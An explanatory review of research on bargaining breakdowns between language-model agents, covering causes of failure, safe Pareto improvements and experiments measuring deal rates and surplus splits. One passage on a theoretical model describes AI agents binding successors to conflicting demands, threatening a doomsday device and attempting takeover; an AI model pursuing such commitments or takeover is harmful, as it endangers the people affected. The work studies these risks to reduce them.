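# Can bargaining failure between language-model agents be reduced? The experimental evidence

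## What is a bargaining failure, and what would a good intervention change?

Bargaining is the process by which parties with different interests try to agree on one of several possible arrangements. Examples include haggling over a price, settling a lawsuit out of court, negotiating a treaty, and dividing water or computing time among people who share it. A bargaining failure, or breakdown, occurs when the parties end up without a deal, or in a damaging conflict, even though some available deal would have left each of them better off. Economists and political scientists have long studied such failures among people, firms and states. Failures can now also occur between agents built on large language models (the kind of system behind a chatbot), which can exchange messages, make offers and close deals for their owners. Researchers have these agents negotiate, change one feature of the setting,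 and measure whether breakdowns become less frequent.

### One buyer and one seller

Suppose a machine is worth 400 to its owner and 500 to a buyer. Trading it creates a surplus of 100, which is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal. The price determines the split, which is how the two sides divide the surplus. At a price of 460, the seller gains 60 and the buyer gains 40. The disagreement outcome is what happens if they do not trade. In this case, the seller keeps the machine, the buyer keeps the money, and neither gains anything. When the alternative to a deal is a lawsuit or a war, disagreement can leave both sides worse off than if they had never met.

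One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if no party is worse off under it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, call the improvement strict if at least one party also gains. Trading at any price between 400 and 500 is a strict Pareto improvement on not trading, so a buyer and seller who walk away here have failed. If the machine were worth only 380 to the buyer, walking away would be the right result, and it would be wrong to count it as a failure in an experiment.

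A move from 460 to 440 is not a Pareto improvement, because the seller loses what the buyer gains. Both prefer trading to not trading, but they disagree about the price, and that disagreement can prevent the trade. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes this kind of problem from collective action problems, in which everyone prefers the same alternative and lacks only the means to reach it. Greater capability should help with the means, but there is no obvious guarantee that it helps when the obstacle is another capable agent who wants a different deal.

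In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate. Both expect mutual defection otherwise, so both would readily accept a binding agreement to cooperate. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see a coin toss to decide who swerves as an improvement, even though it looks fair.

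### Why deals fail

Private information is the most familiar cause. Say the seller can make only one offer and thinks the machine is equally likely to be worth 500 or 420 to the buyer. If she asks 419, either buyer accepts and she gains 19. If she asks 499, only a buyer with the high value accepts, so she gains 99 half the time, or 49.5 on average. She therefore asks 499. If the buyer has the low value, the trade fails, although both would have gained at a price of 410. He cannot fix this by saying the machine is worth 420 to him, because a buyer with the high value would say the same. *Taboo “equilibrium”* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war for this mechanism, in which a party weighs risk against reward without knowing what the other side knows.

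Deals also fail when nobody hides anything, if the two sides make incompatible commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two people leave it to their AI assistants to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0. Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code. Suppose each person believes that the other will probably submit a program that asks for its owner's favorite slot but gives way to any program that always insists on its own. The best reply to such a program is one that always insists, so both people submit one, the assistants name different slots, and there is no meeting. Reading each other's code could reveal this clash but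 not prevent it, because each person had fixed a program before learning what the other had fixed.

Bargaining can also fail because nobody can enforce the promises made. If the buyer must pay 460 before the seller ships the machine, a dishonest seller can keep both the money and the machine. A buyer who foresees this will not pay, so a trade worth 100 does not happen, even though both sides know the price and are happy with it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) deals with an intermediate case, in which each side can check only afterwards whether the other kept its commitment.

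The last cause is error. An agent may misread its own limit, get a sum wrong, reject an offer that is better than no deal, or haggle until the rounds run out. Error matters more in experiments with language models than in most bargaining theory, which tends to assume that agents don't make mistakes. If a clearer prompt reduces breakdowns because the agent stops making arithmetic mistakes, we learn little about the strategic causes.

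The interventions that researchers try match these causes roughly as follows.

| What the experimenter changes | Main cause it targets | How it should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent learns the other's limits or goals | Private information | The seller no longer has to gamble on a high price |
| Each agent can read the other's reasoning or code | Private information, incompatible commitments | Agents see a clash coming while they can still adjust |
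| Agents exchange promises that cost nothing and bind nobody (cheap talk) | Incompatible demands | Both sides settle on the same deal before they act |
| An agent fixes its later conduct in advance (precommitment) | Promises that nobody can enforce | The other side has grounds to rely on the promise |
| The rules enforce payments that depend on what the players do (a contract) | Promises that nobody can enforce | Breaking a promise costs more than it brings in |
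| A third party proposes a deal or moves for the players (a mediator) | Incompatible demands, private information | Both sides respond to one proposal, and each can tell the mediator what it would hide from the other |
| Clearer instructions or a more capable model | Plain error | The agent recognizes a good offer |

Remedies correspond only loosely to the causes of bargaining failure, and a remedy for one cause can make another worse. For example, a device that makes promises believable also makes threats and excessive demands believable.

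### A model of bargaining between AI agents

This last danger is a main concern of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that works on worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, where DiGiovanni is a researcher. In its example, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both bind their successors during the delay, and the demands add up to 120%.

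*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) models the general case with two agents, Alice and Bob, and two phases. At any moment in the first phase, the commitment phase, an agent can do one of three things: commit to some constraint on how it will bargain (never to accept less than half, say), open or close a channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking or building new abilities. An agent's program is the whole procedure it ends up committed to, and it can respond to what it learns about the other agent's program. The commitment phase ends when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to.

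Each program then states its demand and what it will do if the talks fail, which may be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If they are not, as when Alice has locked in 50% and Bob 70%, each agent carries out its stated fallback.

Even capable agents may end up in conflict. Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own, but DiGiovanni explains that her program may demand more from anyone who looked first, since an agent who looks will probably adapt. Bob then has to choose between a safe but worse deal and committing without looking, which may get him a better one. The chance of a better deal also gives him a reason to commit early. A program that lowers its demands whenever it detects a clash has the same weakness, because a counterpart who expects it to back down will ask for more. Alice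 and Bob also cannot rely on thinking alike, because agents who share a theory of rational choice may still model the situation differently. DiGiovanni shows that ability alone does not rule out conflict, but does not claim that conflict is inevitable or even rational, and does not estimate how often it would occur.

The model also assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that there is no private information, and that only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no explicit part. DiGiovanni acknowledges that real cases will have imperfect commitments and private information, but does not expect these to change the conclusions much for the most promising remedies. That judgment is about advanced systems. Full credibility is a strong assumption for an agent whose only commitment is a sentence in its prompt, and private information is a large part of the problem in an ordinary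 price negotiation.

### Fewer failures without a shift in bargaining power

Making one side give in could prevent many failures, but DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives two reasons to avoid interventions that change what an agent demands. An agent that demands more will clash with others more often, and an agent that demands less is easier to exploit. A party may also refuse to join an arrangement that it expects to weaken its position, even if the arrangement would reduce conflict overall.

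The group's preferred remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the original bargaining would have gone. The idea comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), who imagined people sending representatives to play a game for them and asked whether new instructions could guarantee that nobody does worse than under the old ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues write p for the pair of strategies the agents would have used, f for the change, and U for the payoffs. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if U(f(p)) is at least U(p) for both players for every possible p, and higher for at least one player for some p. The change is "safe" because the guarantee covers every possible p, so the parties don't need to know or agree on how the bargaining would otherwise have gone, or agree on what a fair split would be.

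Their example is a war over territory. Instead of fighting, the two parties hold a lottery for the territory, in which each side has the same chance of winning as it would in the war. With invented numbers, say the territory is worth 100, the first party would win the war 60% of the time, and war costs each side 20. Fighting is then worth 40 on average to the first party and 20 to the second, while the lottery is worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second. Each side keeps its odds and avoids the cost of war, provided both accept the 60% figure.

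A renegotiation program applies the same idea to conditional commitments. In the agenda's example, one agent demands 50% of the influence over a successor system's values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each can replace its program with one that makes the same demand but adds a clause saying that if the talks fail and the other program has such a clause too, both will attempt a takeover without the device. The talks still fail, but the conflict that follows is much less destructive. A surrogate goal works similarly for threats. An agent gives its successor a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, so that others threaten the new goal and carrying out a threat does less real damage.

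Sauerberg and Oesterheld build their improvements differently. The players first choose among tokens, which are symbolic moves with no meaning of their own. Binding commitments then translate the result into real actions and payments. The table shows the effect on a version of Chicken in which the second player has an extra option, Concede, that no sensible player would choose unprompted.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
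| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. For instance, the 5 and 3 in the second row come from having the second player Concede, which yields 8 and 0, and then having the first player transfer 3 to the second. Because the new game has the same strategic structure as the old one, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players will play it the same way, so a player who would have dared in the old game will also dare in the new one. This is an assumption about behavior and can't be proved mathematically. If it holds, both players should want the switch whatever they expect from each other, because no payoff is lower than before.

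The second row also shows that a safe intervention can change how the total is divided. The first player gets 5 either way, while the second player's payoff rises from 1 to 3, so neither loses. The lottery and the renegotiation clause leave each side's demands unchanged, which the definition does not require.

Incentives are the harder problem. On the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, the summary of a 2026 post lists three obstacles: the incentive to make higher demands, signaling aggressiveness, and the problem of choosing among several possible improvements. The incentive to demand more resembles moral hazard in insurance. If a failed negotiation does less harm, an agent risks less by asking for more. The agenda therefore considers requiring an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the scheme. A stricter version requires the agent to demand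 only what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everybody, but would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge, meets the first requirement but not the stricter one. Researchers have not settled which of the two they need.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a partial result about which improvement players will choose. Under certain assumptions, each player will prefer a program that guarantees them at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning any outcome on which no Pareto improvement is possible. In the scheduling game this is a payoff of 1 each, the same as slot 3 gives, instead of no meeting. The result depends on players being certain that nobody will punish them for offering to renegotiate. The agenda now treats that belief as open to objection, and adds that the published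 algorithm needs reworking because it makes its fallback offer unconditionally, so others can exploit it. For the buyer and seller, the lowest efficient payoff is a gain of zero, which they also get with no deal. The guarantee therefore adds nothing to a price negotiation that both sides can walk away from. It matters where failure is worse than giving in completely, as in a war.

### Working out who gains

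All of this can be put into one piece of accounting. A side's expected payoff is the chance of a deal times its share of the surplus, plus the chance of no deal times its disagreement payoff:

expected payoff = q × s + (1 − q) × d

Here q is the chance of a deal, s is what the side receives from the surplus if there is a deal, and d is what it gets if there isn't. If failure brings conflict, d is negative, and s must be measured from the same zero point. The war lottery and the renegotiation clause mainly change d. Most experiments with language-model agents try to raise q, at the risk of changing s as well.

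Take an invented case with a surplus of 100 and a disagreement payoff of 0 for both sides.

| | Deals reached | Split | Side A | Side B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 70% | 60/40 | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| After a lopsided intervention | 90% | 80/20 | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| After a split-neutral intervention | 90% | 60/40 | 54 | 36 | 90 |

The lopsided intervention cuts breakdowns from 30% to 10%. On average, it raises the total by 20 but leaves B worse off by 10. Over a hundred negotiations, B gains 20 in each of the twenty that would otherwise have broken down, but loses 20 in each of the seventy that would have closed anyway. The split-neutral intervention reduces breakdowns without changing how the two sides divide the total when they reach a deal, so both are better off. An experimenter who reported only the deal rate, or only the total, would call the two interventions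 equally successful.

B can gain without strict neutrality. If 90% of negotiations end in a deal, B breaks even at a share of about 31, because 0.9 × 31.1 is 28, and A breaks even at about 47. Any split that gives B between 31 and 53 therefore leaves both better off than at the starting point.

The average split can also change without either side losing. Suppose the seventy original deals stay at 60/40 and the twenty rescued ones close at 90/10. The average split among completed deals shifts to about 67/33, yet B's expected payoff rises from 28 to 30. So a change in the average split, though easy for experimental papers to report, does not show whether an intervention has taken something from the weaker side or only rescued deals that were always going to be lopsided. Telling these apart requires each side's expected payoff, with failed negotiations included.

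## How do experiments measure a breakdown, and how often do untreated agents fail?

When a commercial negotiation ends without a deal, outsiders can't easily tell whether one was possible, because they don't know the lowest price the seller would have accepted. In experiments, researchers decide what the goods are worth to each agent and write that value into its prompt. Because they know both sides' values, they can calculate which deals were possible and what each side lost by missing them.

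### One negotiation, from prompt to score

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models negotiate a supply contract. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer resells it to consumers for 60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. A "high-type" buyer expects demand of about 80 units and a "low-type" buyer about 40, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. The buyer knows its own type, but the seller knows only that the two types are equally likely.

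Unsold units bring in nothing. The best order for a high-type buyer is 80 units, of which it sells 76 on average, for a surplus of about 2,160. The best order for a low-type buyer is 40 units, for a surplus of about 960. Both sides get zero if they don't sign. Since a worthwhile contract exists for either type, every negotiation that ends without a deal is a bargaining failure.

The buyer's prompt gives the buyer's role, both sides' profit formulas, the prices and costs, the two demand forecasts and the buyer's true type. It instructs the agent to maximize its own payoff and never to accept a contract that loses money. The seller's prompt is similar, except that the seller has to infer the buyer's type from its behavior. Neither prompt explains how to play well, but both state that the side making a proposal gets the larger share. That statement could affect the split, and Liang and Xu acknowledge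 that their figures for the split hold only under these prompts.

The agents then take turns making offers. The proposer fills in a quantity, a payment, a short message and its reasoning. The responder sees everything except the reasoning and answers "accept" or "reject". After a rejection the roles swap, and the negotiation ends at the first acceptance or after ten rounds. Each extra round reduces a side's profit, multiplying it by a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9 that both agents know.

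Suppose a high-type buyer accepts 80 units for 3,300 in the third round. The seller earns 3,300 minus 2,400 in production costs, or 900. The buyer can expect about 4,560 in sales, so it earns about 1,260, or 58% of the surplus. Efficiency, the share of the possible surplus that the two sides realize, is 100%. If both discount factors are 0.9, the two rounds of delay cut each profit by 19%, so discounted efficiency is 81%. A negotiation that ends without a deal counts as zero efficiency but is excluded from the average split.

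Models give different answers to the same prompt, so Liang and Xu repeated every combination of model and setting 15 times. Measuring the effect of an intervention also requires a control condition, in which the same models negotiate over the same values with a single feature changed. Liang and Xu reran all 2,160 of their main negotiations without messages, so that agents exchanged only numbers and decisions. The deal rate was 98.9% with messages and 96.4% without them. Since everything else stayed the same, the messages probably caused the difference.

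### How often these agents fail

Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a theoretical solution in which each player makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as it sees the other's moves. In this game the equilibrium has no breakdowns. When the buyer opens, its offer reveals its type and the seller accepts at once. When the seller opens, a high-type buyer accepts, while a low-type buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Deals take 1.25 rounds on average. Because the buyer can make a counteroffer, a seller who asks for a high price risks delaying the deal by a round rather than losing it.

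The study tested nine models, each negotiating with a copy of itself. They were a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older "baseline" model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

| | Deals reached | Average rounds | Efficiency | Discounted efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
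| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

Only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations broke down, and 23 of those involved baseline models. Breakdowns lost 1.1% of the available surplus, while badly chosen quantities in otherwise sound contracts lost 2.9%. The loss from delay looks much larger, since the models keep about 66% of the surplus after discounting, compared with 96% in equilibrium. But the discount factor is a number in a prompt, and a round of messages between models takes seconds. Liang and Xu treat discounted efficiency as a stress test, not as an estimate of what delay would cost a real firm.

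The models also divided the surplus more evenly than equilibrium theory predicts. When the seller was patient and the buyer was not, the predicted buyer's share was about 13%, but model buyers got 40%. When the buyer was patient and the seller was not, model buyers got 71%, below the predicted share of about 91%.

This game produces too few breakdowns to test a remedy well. A perfect intervention could raise the overall deal rate by only about one percentage point, and it could not raise the flagship models' rate at all. Comparing remedies requires games in which untreated agents fail often, such as dividing projects when preferences are hidden, or social dilemmas in which models defect by default.

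### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play, in which a model negotiates with a copy of itself, is convenient because it tests one model at a time, but both copies have the same tendencies. Two copies of a model that usually proposes even splits will settle quickly, and the experimenter won't learn what happens when that model meets one that opens by claiming 85%.

Liang and Xu's results show how far self-play and play between different models can diverge. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max played itself, the buyer took 91% of the surplus, but when it bought from Google's Gemini-3-Pro, it got 61%. Much of its success in self-play came from facing a weak seller, since Qwen3-Max kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' flagships. Gemini-3-Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself, yet took 67% when it bought from the other flagships and 48% when it sold to them. It tends to open with a very demanding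 offer, which only a copy of itself matches.

All 1,440 negotiations between different flagship models ended in a deal, as did all those between copies of the same flagship model, so changing the partner caused no breakdowns here. This is weak evidence about games in which agreement is harder, or about partners of unequal ability.

Agents working for different firms will often run on different models, so cross-play comes closer to real use. But when a cross-play negotiation goes badly, it is hard to tell which side was responsible. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a test called TERMS-Bench, in which the counterpart is a program. The program has a hidden limit price, degree of urgency and bargaining stance, and it makes, accepts and refuses offers by fixed formulas with some randomness. A language model only puts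 the program's decisions into words. Every model under test faces the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in the results come from the models. The program reacts to concessions but doesn't plan, so TERMS-Bench cannot show how two strategic agents might drive each other into a deadlock.

### Miscounted breakdowns

Even a simple count of deals can be misleading. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, they score a combined 400 points. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but yields only 300.

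In the unstructured condition, the agents talked freely to try to agree on a division. In one structured condition, they had to send offers and acceptances in a fixed format. In the other, a program also checked each message against the rules before passing it on. Albayaydh and Zhao ran each condition 30 times with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Their software recorded a deal in 27 of the unstructured runs and in all 30 runs of each structured condition.

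The parser, the part of the software that decides whether a conversation contains a deal, looked for the word ACCEPT on its own line and a division stated in a particular form. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations it had scored as failures. In one, the agents had agreed on 60 units of A and 40 of B, but the agent confirming this never wrote ACCEPT. In another, ACCEPT was on the same line as the division. In the third, an agent made a new proposal and accepted it itself in the same message, which is confusion on the agent's part as well as a formatting problem. The first two were real agreements, so the corrected count is 29 deals out of 30.

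Even a few of these errors could bias the comparison, because they all occurred in the control condition. The structured agents sent their decisions in a machine-readable format that the parser could hardly misread, so its mistakes looked like a benefit of structure. An earlier run with a worse parser had measured a 70% success rate for unstructured agents. At that rate, structure would appear to prevent nine breakdowns in 30. If structure had no effect, all nine would occur in the unstructured group only about once in a thousand times. The audit left a single breakdown, which by chance alone was equally likely to occur in either group.

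The audit covered one small model and only the runs scored as failures, so it could not catch the opposite error, in which a parser finds a deal that the agents never made. Liang and Xu checked for both errors by having a model from a different company reread 300 of their negotiations, including all 24 breakdowns. In every case, it agreed with the original scoring on whether there was a deal. Their agents had to enter "accept" or "reject" in a separate field, which makes it much easier for two scorers to agree.

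A badly designed task can also produce breakdowns that have little to do with bargaining. In another of Albayaydh and Zhao's tests, three agents had to divide five tasks among themselves. All three had to agree on exactly the same assignment within six rounds, using a strict message format, and a coding error gave the structured instructions to the agents that were meant to be unstructured. The agents succeeded in 1 run out of 24. Taken at face value, that would be a breakdown rate of 96%, but Albayaydh and Zhao report the result as a failed experiment.

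### Deals that are worse than no deal

Agents can also fail by agreeing to a bad deal. Albayaydh and Zhao cite early tests by Davidson and colleagues (2024) in which models frequently accepted dominated offers, meaning offers worse than another option they had.

Suppose a low-type buyer in the supply game accepts 60 units for 2,500. It can expect to sell only about 40 of them, for about 2,395, though the full order would bring in 3,600 at 60 a unit. The buyer therefore loses about 105, while the seller makes 700. The contract counts as a success in the deal rate and adds to total surplus, although the buyer would have done better to walk away.

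In Liang and Xu's main experiment, 138 contracts left one side with an expected loss, nearly six times the number of breakdowns. In 109 of them the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, and in the other 29 the seller accepted less than its costs. Both sides had instructions in their prompts to reject such contracts. Baseline models accepted them in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-tier models in 0.6%, and flagship models in none. Most of these contracts came from the two models that do not reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Those two are also among the oldest in the study, so Liang and Xu do not claim that reasoning ability alone explains the difference.

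A less severe problem is a deal that beats walking away but gives up most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues separate this from failing to reach a deal by calculating the share of the surplus an agent captures as its deal rate times its average share when it makes a deal. This formula matches the earlier accounting when ending without a deal is worth zero. The table applies it to some of the 13 models they tested on TERMS-Bench, and to a simple rule that moves 30% of the way toward its limit price with every offer.

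| Agent | Deal rate when a deal is possible | Share of surplus per deal | Share of surplus overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| Simple 30% rule | 99.9% | 39% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |

The simple rule ties for first place by deal rate alone. GLM-5.1 misses almost 5% of the possible deals and still earns far more than Doubao, which misses almost none. The scores cover one side only. On a completed deal, Claude's or GLM's gain comes out of the counterpart's share, so a higher score does not mean the two parties together were better off.

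In a third of the TERMS-Bench negotiations, no price suits both sides, so the right result is no deal. Twelve of the 13 models never agreed to a price in such a case, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so about once in 600 attempts. An experimenter who counted every negotiation without a deal as a breakdown would report that even the best models fail a third of the time.

Losses appeared when Zhang and colleagues made the arithmetic harder by adding delivery costs, overheads and lots of up to 50 units. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of negotiations and lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed. It was turning down good deals and accepting bad ones, so an intervention that only made it more willing to agree would reduce the first error but probably increase the second.

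### Refusals that pay off

An agent can bargain well even when others refuse many of its offers, though each refusal looks like a small breakdown. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which agents that provoked many refusals did best. Three players each start with ten chips of two, three or four colors. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody. For every other color, each player has a private value between 10 cents and a dollar, and knows only that the others' values fall in the same range. Players take turns proposing a swap, such as nine green chips for ten blue ones, and each makes three proposals in a game. The other two decide at the same time whether to accept, and if both do, one is picked at random to make the trade.

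Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people, who played 144 games in groups of three. Each person played two games and was paid their gains from one of them in real money. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024) and with groups of "Bayesian" agents, programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have. For each possible swap, it multiplies its own gain by the probability that somebody will accept, and it proposes the swap with the highest result. After each acceptance or refusal, it removes the values that don't fit that response.

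A hypothetical example shows why such an agent puts up with refusals. Suppose a player values blue chips at 90 cents and first offers nine green chips for ten blue. It would gain $4.50, and the chance that at least one other player accepts is about 63%, so the offer is worth $2.82 on average. If it instead offers ten green chips for six blue, the chance of acceptance rises to about 97%, but the gain falls to 40 cents, so the offer is worth 39 cents on average. The first offer is worth about seven times as much, even though it fails more than a third of the time. The same calculation leads a seller with one offer to ask 499 instead of 419.

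The table gives each group's total gain as a percentage of the best possible total, and figures for the accepted swaps in the three-color game.

| | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors | Proposer's average gain per accepted swap | Chips offered per chip requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |
| Humans | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
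| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |

People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o offered many chips in return for few, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. GPT-4o's results were about as good as people's, but it often gave away chips early that it needed for a better swap later. In the two-color game, Gemini lost an average of 31 cents on each of its accepted proposals, even though its prompt told it not to propose a trade that loses money.

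A refusal in this game uses up one of nine turns, and the other players learn something from it. A better measure of breakdown is the share of the best possible total gain still unrealized when the game ends, which was 20–27% for the Bayesian agents, 40–46% for people, 31–46% for GPT-4o and 58–63% for Gemini. Part of this loss is unavoidable. The best possible total assumes a planner who knows everybody's values, and Qian and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite to explain why players who keep their values private cannot be sure of reaching it. In the supply game, by contrast, the equilibrium always ends in a deal. A failure rate of 20% could therefore be close to the best achievable in one game and a sign of serious mistakes in another.

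The Bayesian agents' success also depended on who they traded with. Qian and colleagues tested only groups with one kind of player, so the Bayesian agents traded only with each other, and each accepts any swap that leaves it even slightly better off. A hard bargainer loses fewer deals with such partners than it might with people, who may reject a profitable offer because it seems unfair. The results therefore do not show that a Bayesian agent would outperform humans or language models in a mixed group.

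## Does telling agents each other's private information prevent breakdowns?

If deals fail because each side hides its limits, revealing those limits might help. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten language models in three kinds of market. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested it with pairs of agents that draw on a shared pool of resources. Disclosure helped some buyers and sellers agree and made clashes over shared resources rarer. But it also led some models to divide the gains far less evenly, and in one-round auctions it mostly prevented trades.

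### Bargaining over one price

In the simplest market that Erdogan and colleagues built, a seller can supply an item at cost c to a buyer who values it at v. Two copies of the same model play the seller and the buyer. Costs and values lie between 20 and 100, and the researchers kept 15 pairs in which v is higher than c, so every negotiation without a deal is a breakdown. They ran each pair twice, once with the seller opening and once with the buyer opening, for 30 negotiations per model and condition. Messages alternate up to a limit of two, four or six. If a negotiation reaches the limit, the side that opened makes the last offer, because the other side sends the final message and can only accept or reject.

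The prompts tell both agents to maximize their own payoff and add that agreement and fairness earn nothing extra. Only the information varies:

- Least: each agent knows its own limit, and knows that the other's lies somewhere between 20 and 100.
- Coarse: a verifier also confirms that some price would profit both sides.
- Full: both agents see c and v.

The main comparison is between the coarse and full conditions, so it measures the effect of giving agents the exact numbers when both already know that a deal is possible.

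To judge a deal at price p, Erdogan and colleagues use the normalized Nash score:

score = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

Here v − p is the buyer's gain, p − c is the seller's gain, and v − c is the surplus. If one side's share of the surplus is s, the formula reduces to 4s(1 − s). An equal split scores 1, a 70/30 split 0.84 and a 90/10 split 0.36. A deal that gives everything to one side scores 0, the same as no deal, so the score has to be read alongside the agreement rate.

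The table shows the results when copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 bargained with a limit of four messages. The last three rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that all deals were alike.

| | Coarse information | Full information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals reached | 70% | 93.3% |
| Average score of completed deals | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Split of the surplus | about 70/30 | about 94/6 |
| Larger side's expected share, breakdowns included | 0.49 | 0.87 |
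| Smaller side's expected share, breakdowns included | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Breakdowns fell by more than three quarters, but the side with the smaller share lost most of what it had. This conclusion does not depend on assuming that all deals were alike, which they surely were not. For a given average score, the smaller side does best if every deal is either perfectly even or completely one-sided. With an average of 0.24, it would get half the surplus in 24% of deals and nothing in the rest, or about 0.11 on average once breakdowns count as zero. This is still only around half of 0.21, the least it could have had before.

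Disclosure must also have made deals that would have closed anyway more lopsided. The agents closed 21 deals out of 30 with coarse information and 28 with full information. If the original 21 had kept their average of 0.84 and the seven extra deals had all scored zero, the new average would have been 0.63, but it was 0.24.

Grok 4.7, from xAI, followed the same pattern with six messages. Its agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, while the score among agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, roughly a move from a 67/33 split to a 96/4 split. Under full information, its agents offered fairer prices but settled on other ones. The most balanced offer in each negotiation scored 0.97 on average, compared with 0.79 under coarse information.

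### Who makes the offer

With a limit of two messages, the agent that opens names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. When GPT-5.1 sellers opened, their share of the surplus rose from 68.8% under coarse information to 97.3% under full information. When they responded, their share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. Full information helped whichever side made the offer, buyer or seller.

The machine example from the first section shows why. Suppose the owner values the machine at 400 and thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be 500 or 480. If she can make only one offer, she asks 479, because a certain gain of 79 is better than an even chance of 99. A buyer with the high value then gains 21. If she learns that his value is 500, she asks 499 and he gains 1. They would have traded anyway, so disclosure only moves 20 from him to her. In the earlier version, where the low value was 420,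 the seller asked 499 and lost half the trades. Disclosure would save all of those trades, because she would ask a low-value buyer for 419. Disclosure therefore prevents a breakdown when the seller would otherwise have asked for more than the buyer's value, but when she would have asked a low price anyway, it only raises the price a high-value buyer pays.

Disclosure therefore hurts the responding side, so an owner whose agent always responded would be much worse off. If the agent instead opened half the time, its owner would gain from disclosure in the long run, because more deals would close and the lopsided splits would roughly cancel out.

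Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact numbers to one side only. When the seller opened a two-message negotiation, informing only the seller raised its average gain for all ten models, compared with giving both sides coarse information. When the buyer opened, it left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten. The seller could then only accept or reject, so it had little use for the buyer's limit. The uninformed buyer also lacked the verifier's assurance that a deal was possible, which may have made it bid lower.

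Longer conversations reduced the opener's advantage for most models. With full information and only two messages, the deals that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol completed were almost entirely one-sided, scoring 0.02 and 0.06. With six messages, both averaged 0.83. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 0.24 to 0.92. At six messages, full disclosure improved the overall score, which counts breakdowns as zero, for seven of the ten models, all except GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

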